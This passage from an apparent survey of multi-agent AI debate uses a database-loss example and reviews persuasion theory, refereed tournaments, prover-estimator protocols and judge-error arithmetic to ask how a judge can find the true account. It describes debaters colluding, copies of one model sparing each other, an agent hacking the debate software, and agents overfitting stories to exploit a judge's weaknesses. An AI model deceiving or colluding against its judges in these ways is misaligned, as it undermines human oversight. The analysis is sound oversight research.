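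Several later results concern Bayesian persuasion, in which each party chooses what kind of evidence to produce and the judge updates by Bayes' rule. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) show that competition can increase or decrease how much the parties reveal. They identify a condition on the available evidence under which competing parties never reveal less than they would by colluding, whatever their preferences. Roughly, each party must be able to bring about any more informative outcome by itself, given what the others reveal. An AI agent with access to only some of the logs wouldn't meet this condition.

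Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove a stronger result for any number of parties whose payoffs add up to a constant. Each party designs an experiment before knowing its outcome, and each could design one that settles the question. There is always an equilibrium in which the judge learns everything. This is the only kind of equilibrium if, for every pair of possible truths, some party's payoff is nonlinear in the judge's belief between the two. Any party can secure its full-disclosure payoff by revealing everything itself, so with a constant total, every party gets exactly that payoff in equilibrium. Under the nonlinearity condition, some party could exploit any remaining doubt to do better, so no equilibrium can leave the judge in doubt.

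Free-riding doesn't arise in this model because any party can reveal the whole truth without effort or expense. Agents investigating a lost database may not be able to do this. Ravindran and Cui find that when parties have only a very limited set of experiments, their result fails and competition can reduce what the judge learns. A version of the result still holds if each party has a single suitable experiment but can repeat it as often as it likes. Unlike the parties in the model, AI debaters usually choose what to say after they have seen the evidence. A company could come closer to the model by having each agent name a test and say what each result would mean before the company runs it.

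Adding parties can also make each one more forthcoming. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each party reveals information about the quality of its own proposal to persuade the judge to choose it. Each discloses more as the number of parties grows, approaching full disclosure in the limit. This fits the five-account arithmetic, in which supporting one's own account helps a debater more than attacking a rival's. But the model offers little evidence about refutation, since no party in it reveals anything about another's proposal. Competition also has some experimental support, though only with two parties. In Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion*, two competing senders revealed more in total than a single sender did.

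*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies parties who can conceal evidence but can't lie, and whose payoffs are linear in the judge's belief. If messages are free, each party discloses as much as it would alone, so extra parties help the judge. If disclosing is costly, each party discloses less when others are present, and the judge can end up worse off even when the parties have opposing interests. If concealing is costly, each party discloses more when others are present. These results extend to any finite number of parties.

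When disclosure is costly, a party undecided about revealing a fact knows that silence will leave the judge with too low an opinion of its case. But it also expects other parties' evidence to move the judge back toward the truth on average, so silence does it less harm. Kartik and colleagues emphasize that this isn't free-riding, because it also happens between opponents. In AI debate, a limit on turns or computation probably acts as a disclosure cost. Penalizing an agent whenever someone discovers that it withheld relevant evidence would have the opposite effect. Their proof assumes that the parties' evidence is independent once the truth is fixed, which isn't the case for agents reading the same logs.

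### Three ways to pay debaters

Under a winner-takes-all rule, a debater gains from a refutation only if it could change whether that debater wins. In the database case, the agent blaming an intruder could win by refuting the account that blames the migration agent. The agent blaming the script would gain nothing from the same refutation, because the agent blaming an intruder would then win. The rule also encourages gambling by debaters who are behind, usually four of the five in a five-way debate. Irving and colleagues point out that a debater who is behind benefits from anything that makes the outcome more variable, possibly including misleading statements.

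Ravindran and Cui's theorem gives this rule some support, because an all-or-nothing prize is nonlinear in the judge's belief. Their condition holds here only if the judge can reject every account and, when it does, splits the reward equally to keep the total constant. If the judge must name a winner, the winning agent earns the same whether the judge is certain of its account or only finds it more likely than the others, so no agent gains by revealing that all the accounts are false.

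Rewarding agents according to the judge's final probabilities gives a trailing agent less reason to gamble, but an agent that refutes a rival still shares the gain with bystanders. In the discussion under *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020), Vanessa Kosoy suggests giving two debaters rewards of p₁ − p₂ and p₂ − p₁, where p₁ and p₂ are the judge's probabilities that each answer is correct. One could extend this to five agents by subtracting the average probability of an agent's rivals from its own. If the five probabilities add up to 100%, though, this only rescales the agent's own probability, and the bystanders still gain as much as the refuter.

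Rewarding debaters by probability has another problem. Before anyone knows what a test will show, a Bayesian judge's expected probability after the test equals the probability before it. An agent therefore expects to gain nothing by running the test. Ravindran and Cui find that agents with linear payoffs are indifferent between revealing everything and revealing nothing. In the five-account example, A gains from refuting E only because A already knows about the flaw.

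Debaters who are indifferent to honesty are at least better than debaters with a reason to mislead. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies parties who each know only their own part of the truth. Suppose two sellers each have a good product with probability one half, independently, and the buyer picks whichever looks better. If one seller is honest, the other makes a sale 3/8 of the time by also being honest (when the buyer breaks ties fairly), but half the time by always claiming to be good. Teja and colleagues show that the buyer can remove this incentive to mislead by committing in advance to choose at random, with each seller's chance of being chosen depending linearly on the buyer's beliefs. Honesty is then an equilibrium for any number of parties.

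If exactly one account is true, their example of such a rule amounts to choosing each account with the probability that it is true. A developer wouldn't need to act at random, since it could reward agents according to these probabilities and still act on the most probable account. But Teja and colleagues guarantee only that an honest equilibrium exists, and under this rule uninformative agents would be rewarded just as much.

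A more direct remedy is to reward each refutation that stands. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes this for two debaters. After each turn, the judge assesses the new argument as if nobody will refute it. A debater gets 1 point for an apparently decisive refutation and nothing for conceding, and loses 2 points when the opponent refutes it. Attempting a refutation is worthwhile only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as to be refuted in turn. The penalty is larger than the reward because the debate might end at any moment. If the penalty were 1 point, a debater could win back a lost point with a dishonest reply and hope the debate ended before the opponent could refute it.

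Honesty is an equilibrium under these rules, but it may not be the only one, since the judge might accept fake refutations. The proposal cites an objection from Vojtech Kovarik, who argues that any scoring that isn't zero-sum tempts debaters to overlook each other's flaws to keep their combined reward high. After a discussion in the comments, the author conceded that the proposal offers little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring.

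The case for rewarding refutations is stronger with many debaters, because the refuter keeps the whole prize however many rivals there are. An agent can also earn a point by exposing a bad objection to a rival's account, which it would usually have no reason to do under the other two rules. The judge should reward only the first agent to refute an account, or four agents could each earn a point for saying that the disks are healthy. Agents would still rush to refute the easiest targets. Making the prize proportional to how much the refuted account's probability falls would correct this, but bring back the extra reward for attacking the leader.

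The size of the penalty also affects alliances. If a refutation gains the refuter more points than its victim loses, two allies can gain by planting errors for each other to find. If the victim loses more, as in the original proposal, any refutation between allies, staged or real, lowers their combined score, so they do best by staying silent about each other's errors. If the reward and penalty are equal, refuting each other leaves their combined score unchanged. Of the three rules, only rewarding each refutation restores the individual incentive to refute, and it works best when the agents don't care about one another's scores. Another option is to have the agents debate their accounts in pairs, so that each debate is zero-sum again.

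### Several debaters from one model

Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters, so that neither is strong enough to tell lies that the other can't refute. Two copies with a zero-sum reward gain nothing by cooperating within the game, but they might still collude to escape it. Irving and colleagues consider an agent that hacks the debate software so that both agents win forever, and they hope its opponent would report the attempt to win.

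With many debaters, copies of one model can gain at the other debaters' expense without breaking any rules. If three of five debaters are copies, they can spare one another and attack the other two. Training could encourage this if it rewards the model for the three copies' combined score.

Copies also tend to give the same answer, and abramdemski worries that this would leave the judge with nothing to compare and training with no signal. Rohin Shah suggests sampling again until the answers differ, or rewarding variety early in training and gradually withdrawing the reward. Kosoy would assign each debater a fixed answer. Both approaches have a drawback with many agents, because if five debaters must give five incompatible answers, at least four must defend false ones.

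Adding debaters may make collusion harder, for two reasons. First, each new agent might expose the lie. If each of four agents has an independent 30% chance of doing so, at least one will expose it 76% of the time. Second, allies have to divide their winnings. In a winner-takes-all debate, an agent that has settled for a third of the prize could betray its two partners and perhaps take all of it. Both arguments are much weaker for copies of the same agent. Four copies that always act alike would expose the lie only 30% of the time, and a copy considering betrayal can expect the others to be considering it too.

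Sanesi and Vaccari prove a result that supports the same conclusion, for parties who all know the truth and lose something by lying. If the judge believes whatever all but one of them report, there is an equilibrium in which everyone tells the truth, because a lone liar takes that loss without changing what the judge believes. This requires at least three parties, since with two the judge can't tell which one is the exception. But Sanesi and Vaccari don't show that the result holds when several parties lie together. If four of five agents are copies telling the same lie, a judge following this rule would believe them.

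## Comparing accounts two at a time: guarantees, costs and errors

A judge who hears accounts in pairs never has to keep more than two in mind. Whether the true account survives depends on how reliably the judge decides each debate. When the dispute is over the result of a computation, even a very weak judge can decide correctly every time.

### Checking one step of a computation

In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) consider a client who sends a long computation to several servers and trusts none of them. They show that the client can determine the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. This guarantee is much stronger than a majority vote's because it holds even when the honest server is heavily outnumbered.

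The method works because a program runs as a sequence of small steps, and each state of the machine fully determines the next. If two servers start from the same state and report different results, there must be a first step at which they diverged. A referee acting for the client finds it by first asking both servers for the state of the machine halfway through. If their answers match, the referee searches the second half, and otherwise the first. Each question halves the range, much as Bob's choices do in the prime-counting example, so a computation of ten billion steps takes about 34 questions. The referee then carries out the one disputed step to see which server got it wrong.

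The servers send a hash of the state each time instead of the full state. A hash is a short fingerprint, designed so that finding two different states with the same hash is infeasible. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum also built a prototype for Windows programs and ran it on commercial cloud servers.

The guarantee holds only if at least one server is honest, because the referee never examines a step on which both sides agree. Suppose two dishonest servers make the same error at step 5 and first disagree at step 100. The referee checks step 100 and declares one of them the winner, even though its final result is wrong. So this method also can't detect when every account is false.

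### A knockout tournament with one honest party

*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) describes two straightforward ways to extend the search to many parties. In the first, all the parties take part in a series of rounds, each of which eliminates at least one dishonest party. In the second, every party faces everyone who disagrees with it at the same time. With 300 dishonest parties, the honest party might have to go through 300 rounds in the first case and defend itself in 300 simultaneous disputes in the second. This is a practical problem for blockchains, shared ledgers that can do little computation themselves and often let anyone join, because an attacker can enter under hundreds of names.

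In a knockout tournament, the honest party would play only about log₂ *n* matches against *n* − 1 opponents, but the simplest version can eliminate the correct result, as Nehab and Teixeira (2022) explain in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*. A dishonest party can report the correct final result and then lose on purpose by giving false answers during the search for the disputed step. If the referee let this party represent everyone who had reported the correct result, that result would be eliminated. The honest party therefore has to defend its result itself, and the referee has to treat parties who agree on the result as a team whose members may still disagree about the steps in between. In the worst case, colluding parties can force the honest party to justify every step of the computation, which saves the referee no work compared with running the computation itself.

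They make each party commit to the whole history of the computation before the tournament begins. The party hashes the state after every step, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. The referee can check any later answer against that hash, so nobody can give false answers during the search without being caught. Parties who submit the same hash have committed to the same history, and any of them can safely defend it. The tournament is now between claims instead of parties, so nobody gains anything by entering the same claim under a hundred names.

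Nehab and Teixeira tested this on the electricity bills of 100 households, a computation of about ten billion instructions. They entered one honest machine and 300 dishonest ones, which altered the data at various points, and the honest machine won. The tournament took nine rounds and 128 minutes, with all the machines running on a single computer. A tournament still needs *n* − 1 matches to eliminate *n* − 1 claims, but the honest party takes part in only a few of them.

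AI debate could borrow the idea of committing in advance. In the database case, each agent could submit a full timeline before seeing the others' accounts, and any agent could then defend any timeline. But a timeline in ordinary language would leave gaps, which its defender could later fill to suit the argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* offers a partial remedy. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organizers save a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has developed since, so a debater who keeps changing what the statement means is likely to contradict the copy.

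In AI debate, the dispute usually doesn't come down to a step that a referee can simply carry out. If the agents disagree about whether the script deletes the data when run on last night's backup, the company can run it. But no such test would show whether someone stole a password last month.

### One experiment in place of thousands

The checkable fact can be whether a model's prediction is correct, rather than a step in a program. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) study a researcher who has to choose the more accurate of two models. Two competing advisers, called provers, help the researcher, and one of them is honest. In the paper's example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking one prediction can mean making the proteins and imaging them.

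In the simplest version, the researcher draws a random sample of proteins and asks both provers for the models' predictions and the true results. If the provers agree on everything, the researcher can use their figures, since one of the provers is honest. If they disagree anywhere, the researcher checks one disputed figure directly and accepts all the other figures from whichever prover got that one right, so one experiment replaces thousands.

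In a harder version, the models differ on so few cases that a random sample would probably miss them. When the researcher measures error by counting wrong predictions and all cases are equally likely, the chosen model's error rate is, with high probability, at most 1 + ε times the better model's, where ε can be as small as the researcher likes. The researcher still makes only one direct check, but with a single prover would have to check nearly every case to get the same accuracy. The provers do the extra work instead, which may take an exponential amount of computation if they know nothing about the models in advance.

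Canetti and colleagues define the problem for any number of models but give protocols for only two. One way to extend them is a knockout tournament, but the errors could compound. If ε is 1%, the winner among 16 models, after four rounds, could be up to 1.01⁴ times as inaccurate as the best one, or about 4% worse. For more general measures of error, their protocol only guarantees a factor of 3 + ε per comparison. Over four rounds that factor could grow to more than 81, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful.

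If a prover is right about one disputed figure, believing the rest of its account makes sense only if the honest prover never makes mistakes. An AI agent investigating a database in good faith might misread a log entry. If the judge happened to check that entry, the judge would dismiss everything else the agent had reported and believe its opponent.

### When nobody can find the error

The judge can't answer most questions that call for debate by checking one fact, and has to rely on the debaters to find the flaw in a false argument. The debaters may be unable to find it even when they both know that the argument's conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

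They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number known to be the product of smaller numbers that nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, and argues that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can run a quick test showing that the number has factors, so one of the two claims must be false. But the honest debater can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor is. If the judge picks one of the claims at random, the dishonest debater splits it in two again, and so on. After 20 such splits there are about a million small claims. If only one of them is false, a judge who follows a random path will find it about once in a million debates.

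The honest debater can only reply that there is an error somewhere and that each step has a small chance of containing it. The dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's long, correct proof that the test works. In both cases the judge sees a long argument with no error found in the steps examined so far.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge, since the honest debater could point out that an error in a standard proof should be much easier to find than a factor. But they report that they could construct arguments like it for every physics question they were studying, and couldn't find a way to tell them from honest ones. To construct such an argument, the debater picks a claim related to the answer it has to defend, one that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then argues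 that the claim is true and implies the answer. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false but plausible claims to support nearly anything.

An honest argument can also be so long that the judge isn't accurate enough to evaluate it. In one of Barnes and Christiano's examples, the two sides' largest disagreement about any final claim was between 96% and roughly 100%. To favor the honest debater on such claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they consider probably unreasonable.

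An unrefuted argument is even weaker evidence when there are many accounts. If five agents each present a long argument for a different cause and nobody can find an error in any of them, a judge who accepts every unrefuted argument would have to accept all five. Rejecting all long arguments would mean rejecting the true account too.

### Putting a probability on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes the critic's task from finding a false claim to estimating probabilities. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more if the error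 was larger.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that one must be false and gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The claim Alice picks will probably be true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If she hides an error in the same way in the next round, he is off by at most about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little from an error that she can't locate herself, and if she could locate it, she could no longer claim ignorance.

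Alice does better with an honest argument if she knows the answer to every claim in it. Whenever Bob's probabilities are too low, she picks the claim he is most wrong about. Eventually he has to correct himself, contradicting his earlier estimate, or the human contradicts him. Because the stakes rise each round, what Alice wins at that point outweighs what she lost before.

But Bob could also defeat a correct argument by doubting every part of it slightly. If Alice needs 20 independent claims to be true and Bob gives each a 95% chance, her conclusion has a probability of only 36%. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose Alice argues that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting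 studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If an argument needs all *q* of its claims to be true, ρ is *q*.

The guarantees come with several further conditions:

- Bob wins against a dishonest Alice on average over many questions, and may lose on a particular one.
- Alice has to settle on a strategy first, and Bob's winning strategy depends on hers.
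- The human's answers at the end are correct by definition.
- The bound on Bob's computation, relative to Alice's, includes a factor of 2³*q*, where 3*q* is the exponent. This is 64 for two claims per round but about a billion for ten.

The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. The protocol rejects an unstable argument from Alice even when the argument is correct, so the protocol is stronger on safety than on completeness.

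*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes two of these conditions. In its protocol, Alice also says which of her claims are true. Bob first checks how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them, and she loses immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a claim at random, with probabilities chosen so that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one if her conclusion is false. He doesn't need to know which claims are false or adapt to Alice's strategy. Honesty is now each player's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other player does.

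With *d* rounds, a single debate has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of exposing a false conclusion. If ρ = 4 and there are three rounds, this minimum is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would expose a false account 95% of the time. Checking everything would take far more work, because 99 claims per round would produce 99³, or nearly a million, final claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

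Protocols like these test one account at a time, so a judge with 20 accounts would need 20 tests and could end up rejecting every account. To catch all 19 false accounts 95% of the time, the judge would need about 375 debates per account, only twice as many as to catch a single false account. The debates needed per account grow slowly with the number of accounts because Bob picks new claims in each debate, which makes his failures independent.

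Unlike a majority vote over studies, an account of an incident is usually false if any one of its parts is false. The intruder account, for example, requires that someone obtained the credentials, got in without leaving an unfamiliar login and had a reason to delete the data. An account with ten necessary parts has ρ = 10, and after three rounds with ρ = 10 the chance of exposing an error falls to 1 in 1,000. Independent evidence for the same conclusion would lower ρ, but an agent can't always find any.

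Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether a second debater is needed. They object that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. They replace the opponent with a mathematical proof protocol when a computation relies on many human judgments and its result is robust, meaning that it would stay the same if a small fraction of those judgments were wrong. If errors in 5% of the judgments wouldn't change the result, it can be false only when more than 5% are wrong, and a random sample of 60 would then include a wrong one over 95% of the time. The prover must also show that the result follows from the judgments. If the result depends on every judgment, the judge may have to check them all.

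This is a serious challenge to debate when the evidence is plentiful and redundant. It is a weaker challenge in the database case, where there are only four agreed pieces of evidence and a judge can't sample 60. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people. That would correct careless answers, but not a mistake that everyone makes.

### A judge who is right 80% of the time

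An honest party in a refereed tournament wins every match, so it doesn't matter how many matches there are. It matters a great deal if the judge can make mistakes. Suppose exactly one account is true, and the judge prefers it to any false account 80% of the time, independently in each debate. In a knockout tournament of *n* accounts, where *n* is a power of two, the true account has to win log₂ *n* debates in a row, so its chance of winning the tournament is

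0.8^(log₂ *n*)

The judge could instead hear all the accounts together and choose once. In one simple model, the judge chooses each account with probability proportional to its weight, which is 4 for the true account and 1 for each false one. These weights match the 80% for two accounts. With *n* accounts, the true one wins with probability 4/(*n* + 3).

| Accounts | Random guess | Single choice | Knockout tournament | Debates in the knockout | Debates between all pairs |
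|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 25% | 57% | 64% | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 13% | 36% | 51% | 7 | 28 |
| 16 | 6% | 21% | 41% | 15 | 120 |

Both methods get worse as the number of accounts grows, but the knockout gets worse more slowly because the true account faces only some of its rivals. With 16 accounts, it faces four of its 15 rivals, so the judge would have to be right in 97.4% of debates to have a 90% chance of picking it, since 0.974⁴ is about 0.9.

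The comparison with a single choice among all the accounts is less certain than the knockout figures, because it depends on how a judge's preferences between pairs carry over to a longer list. A judge who sees them all at once might notice that one account explains something the others ignore, or might be too overwhelmed to choose sensibly.

The knockout figures depend on assumptions too. If some cases are easier than others, the true account wins more often than the table shows. For example, a judge who is always right in half of all cases and right 60% of the time in the other half is right 80% of the time on average, but would pick the true account out of 16 about 56% of the time instead of 41%. But the false accounts that reach the later rounds are the ones the judge finds most convincing, so the later debates may be harder than the earlier ones.

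Debating every pair of *n* accounts takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 debates. The judge can then pick the account with the most wins, so a single loss no longer eliminates the true account. Under the same assumptions, and if false accounts beat each other half the time, this raises the chance of picking the true account out of 16 from 41% to roughly three quarters. With four accounts and ties broken at random, the judge has a 64% chance of picking the true account after six debates, the same as in a knockout with three.

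### Random errors and fixed errors

If the judge's errors are random, a knockout among the 16 accounts with each match repeated seven times is a better use of debates than hearing all 120 pairs. It takes 105 debates. If each verdict is right 80% of the time, a majority of seven is right 96.7% of the time, so the true account would win the knockout 87% of the time. With nine repetitions, a match would be right 98% of the time, more than the 97.4% required.

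The blockchain protocol *Dave* has a related safeguard. An attacker may be able to delay the honest party's messages past a deadline, so that the party loses a match even though its claim is true. Nehab and colleagues therefore eliminate a claim only after it has lost more matches than such delays could cause. This works because they assume a limit on the total time an attacker can delay messages. A judge of AI debate has no comparable limit on how often a false account can win.

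Repetition helps only if the judge might decide differently the next time. A judge who always believes an account that cites a technical document, or never understands why a missing login matters, would make the same mistake each time they heard the same two accounts. Even when verdicts vary, repetition makes the final decision less accurate if the judge is wrong more often than right on a particular pair. If the judge picks the true account 40% of the time, a majority of nine verdicts picks it only 27% of the time.

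An accuracy of 80% doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes. Suppose the judge is always wrong in 10% of matches and right 89% of the time in the others, which also averages 80%. Repeating the debates can raise the average to at most 90%, so the true account would win a tournament of 16 accounts at most 66% of the time.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) cites a proof that a knockout tournament's chance of failure can be made vanishingly small if at least one candidate might be correct and the judge does better than chance. A judge with a fixed weakness doesn't do better than chance on the pairs that weakness affects.

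Changing the conditions of a debate sometimes turns a fixed error into a random one. AI judges tend to favor an account because of its position in the prompt, so Guan and Du have the judge compare each pair in both orders, and pick a winner at random if the verdicts conflict. They also ask separate judges to compare different aspects of the candidates, such as their logic or their use of domain knowledge, so that a weakness on one aspect doesn't have to decide the match. These measures work for weaknesses that the designer has thought of, or that differ between judges.

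More accounts make it more likely that one of them meets a fixed weakness. If each false account has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of *m* false accounts does is

1 − 0.95^*m*

The chance that at least one false account exploits a weakness is 5% with one false account, 19% with four and 62% with 19. So a judge who would almost always be safe with two accounts would more often than not face such an account when there are 20.

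How much damage this does depends on the weakness. If the judge prefers the flawed account to every other, that account will win both a knockout and a full set of pairs. If the judge prefers it only to the true account, the two may never meet in a knockout. In a knockout among 16 accounts, the true account meets at most four of its 15 rivals. The chance that it meets one with such an advantage is at most 19%, while the chance that at least one of the 15 has such an advantage is 54%. In a full set of pairs, the true account would certainly meet that rival, but could lose to it and still finish with the most wins.

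The 62% also assumes that each false account's chance of fooling the judge is independent of the others. If the 19 false accounts came from copies of one model telling the same story, the chance that at least one succeeds would be close to 5%. But if the agents have learned from earlier verdicts what this judge tends to believe, each may have much more than a 5% chance. At 20% each, the chance that at least one of the 19 succeeds is nearly 99%.

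## Why the best-fitting story can mislead: theory and experiments on people

Experiments have found that many people believe whichever account best fits the evidence, without asking how probable it was to begin with. An agent could exploit this in a human judge by adjusting its account until it fits. In the database case, the agent blaming an intruder added a stolen password to its account, which improved the fit but lowered the account's prior probability. When many agents do the same, the judge has many overfitted accounts to choose from, and the true one may not fit best.

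### Persuasion without new evidence

The economic models of interested parties described earlier concern people who reveal or withhold facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, consider persuaders who only interpret facts that everyone already knows. A persuader offers what economists call a model, a statement of how probable the evidence would be under each possible answer. ("Story" avoids confusion with AI models.) The listener works out how well each story fits:

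fit = Σ P(answer) × P(evidence | answer, story)

The sum runs over the possible answers. The listener adopts the story with the highest fit and then applies Bayes' rule as if that story were certainly true. An ideal judge would also consider how plausible each story was in advance and keep some weight on the other stories.

In the working paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) give the example of an investor considering an entrepreneur's sixth startup, after the first two failed and the next three succeeded. The investor starts out thinking that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. In this example, the true story is that one rate governs all the startups. Under that story, the record had a probability of 1.7%, and the sixth startup has a 57% chance of success. A persuader claims that the rate changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups matter. Under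 this story, the record had a probability of 8.3%, and the sixth startup has an 80% chance of success. The false story fits the record five times as well as the true one, so the investor adopts it.

The persuader could have put the change after any of the first four startups and chose the place that fit best. An investor who realized this could average over all four places, which would cut the fit of "something changed" from 8.3% to 3.8%. If the investor also thought beforehand that a change was as likely as no change, the estimate for the sixth startup would be 70%. A longer record would help the persuader by offering more places to put the change.

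A story that fits the evidence well can change a listener's belief only so much, because evidence that was likely whatever the answer can't do much to favor one answer. To raise a listener's belief in a claim from *p* to *q*, a story can have a fit of at most *p*/*q*. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody could use one successful free throw to convince a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James. Such players are extremely rare, so the story would have to imply that successful free throws are extremely rare too, and the fan knows they aren't.

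Competition between persuaders makes overfitting worse. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that an intruder deleted the database, and a search of the company's servers then finds hacking tools. An honest agent explains that such searches find tools in 90% of cases with an intruder and 30% of cases without one. This story has a fit of 0.6 and would raise the judge's estimate to 75%. An opponent replies that every company's servers contain such tools. That story has a fit of 1, because it makes the finding certain, and it leaves the estimate at 50%. A judge who adopts the best-fitting story therefore learns nothing from the search. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition tends to neutralize evidence in this way.

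They also find that a persuader who wants the listener to reach the correct belief is often better off telling an untrue story. In the example, the honest agent could say that the search always finds tools if there was an intruder and finds them a third of the time otherwise. This story also brings the judge to 75%, but it raises the fit from 0.6 to 0.67. Training agents on such a judge's verdicts would reward even an honest agent for overstating what the evidence means.

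Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners don't invent their own stories and don't take into account that the persuader chose a story after seeing the facts. They report that their main results still hold when listeners average over stories or are more skeptical of biased persuaders. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computation a person or machine needs to find a good story as an important limit on persuasion. AI debaters can probably try out far more stories than human ones, so they may well overfit more.

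### A story for every result

It might seem that agents who have to explain the evidence before anyone has seen it can't overfit. Aina (2024), in *Tailored Stories*, shows that they can if the listener hears several stories. Suppose the company hasn't yet searched its servers, and the judge again puts the probability of an intruder at 50%. The judge hears two stories:

- An intruder always leaves tools behind. Without an intruder, the search would find tools 25% of the time.
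- An intruder always removes the tools. Without an intruder, the search would find nothing 25% of the time.

If the search finds tools, the first story has a fit of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and the second has a fit of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The judge adopts the first, and the judge's probability of an intruder rises to 0.5/0.625, or 80%. If the search finds nothing, the judge adopts the second story and again ends at 80%, so the search result makes no difference to the judge's final belief about the intruder.

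A judge who gives the two stories equal prior weight and applies Bayes' rule keeps the probability of an intruder at 50%. After the search finds tools, the judge gives the first story a weight of 0.625 and the second 0.375. The first implies an 80% chance of an intruder, and the second rules one out, since an intruder would have removed the tools. The probability of an intruder is therefore 0.625 × 80% + 0.375 × 0% = 50%. A judge who applies Bayes' rule can't expect to revise this probability in the same direction whatever the search finds.

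Aina works out exactly which beliefs a set of stories can produce. For each possible result, there is a highest fit that a story can have while producing the desired belief. If these fits add up to at least 1, the stories can produce all the desired beliefs. In the example they add up to 1.25. To raise a belief from *p* to *q* whichever of two results occurs, the condition is 2*p*/*q* ≥ 1, so *q* can be at most twice *p*. A judge who starts at 50% could end up certain, but one who starts at 10% could reach only 20%.

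More possible results give the persuader more freedom. The persuader can lead the judge to any set of beliefs if the least probable answer has a prior of at least 1 divided by the number of results. With ten possible results, the judge who starts at 10% could become certain of an intruder whichever one occurs. In the database case, the judge gave five hypotheses a prior of 20% each, well above the required 1/16, since four yes-or-no items of evidence can come out in 16 ways. If the agents had described their stories before the judge saw any of the evidence, Aina's limits would not have ruled out any set of beliefs.

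A persuader can escape the limits entirely by making the listener expect a result that can't occur. For example, the judge who starts at 10% might hear two stories in which a search would almost always find a ransom note if there were no intruder. When the search finds tools, the first story fits poorly but still better than the second, and both make an innocent explanation unlikely. The judge becomes almost certain that there was an intruder, and would become so even if the search found nothing.

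Judges who have their own story are harder to mislead, because the agents' stories have to fit better than theirs. But this protects them mainly when they expected the result. A judge might start at 50% and think the search has an 80% chance of finding tools. If the search finds tools, no story can raise the judge above 62.5%. If it finds nothing, the judge's own story fits badly, and a rival story could raise the judge to 100%.

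The result also holds when different agents supply the stories, because it depends only on which stories the listener has heard. Aina notes that listeners may even be less sensitive to the contradiction in that case. An obvious safeguard for AI debate, making each agent commit to one interpretation before a test, can therefore fail. Two agents could each commit to a different one of the stories above without coordinating, and the judge would still end at 80% whatever the test showed.

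An opponent who must commit to one story can't prevent this, because its fits to the two results add up to 1 and so can't both exceed 0.625. The opponent would need a second story, an ally, or a chance to respond after the search. Aina leaves to future research what uncoordinated persuaders with different aims would choose to say, so the theory doesn't predict how often this would happen in a real debate.

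Two judges who start with different priors could also become more confident in opposite verdicts after hearing the same accounts and seeing the same evidence. In Aina's election example, voters hear one account that the count is almost always accurate and another that officials have rigged it against a candidate named Bob. Voters who start 70% sure that Bob is the rightful winner end up more than 99% sure if officials report that he won and 82% sure if they report that he lost. Voters who start at 30% end up below 1% either way.

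### How people weigh two rival models

In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) tested whether people adopt the best-fitting story. They recruited 300 people in the United States for an online experiment with two bags, A and B, each holding six balls. Two "robots" proposed different numbers of purple and orange balls for each bag. The computer chose one robot at random to fill the bags, then chose a bag at random and drew a ball from it. Participants saw the ball and both proposals, and stated the probability that the ball came from bag A. Each robot also gave the correct probability under its own proposal, so participants only had to decide how to combine two numbers.

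In one task, the first robot put one purple ball in bag A and three in bag B, while the second put five in A and one in B. The answers are:

| Ball drawn | First robot: fit, probability of A | Second robot: fit, probability of A | Best-fitting model | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 33%, 25% | 50%, 83% | 83% | 60% |
| Orange | 67%, 63% | 50%, 17% | 63% | 43% |

Someone who adopts the best-fitting model becomes more confident in bag A whichever ball the computer draws, even though, by Bayes' rule, a purple ball favors A and an orange ball favors B.

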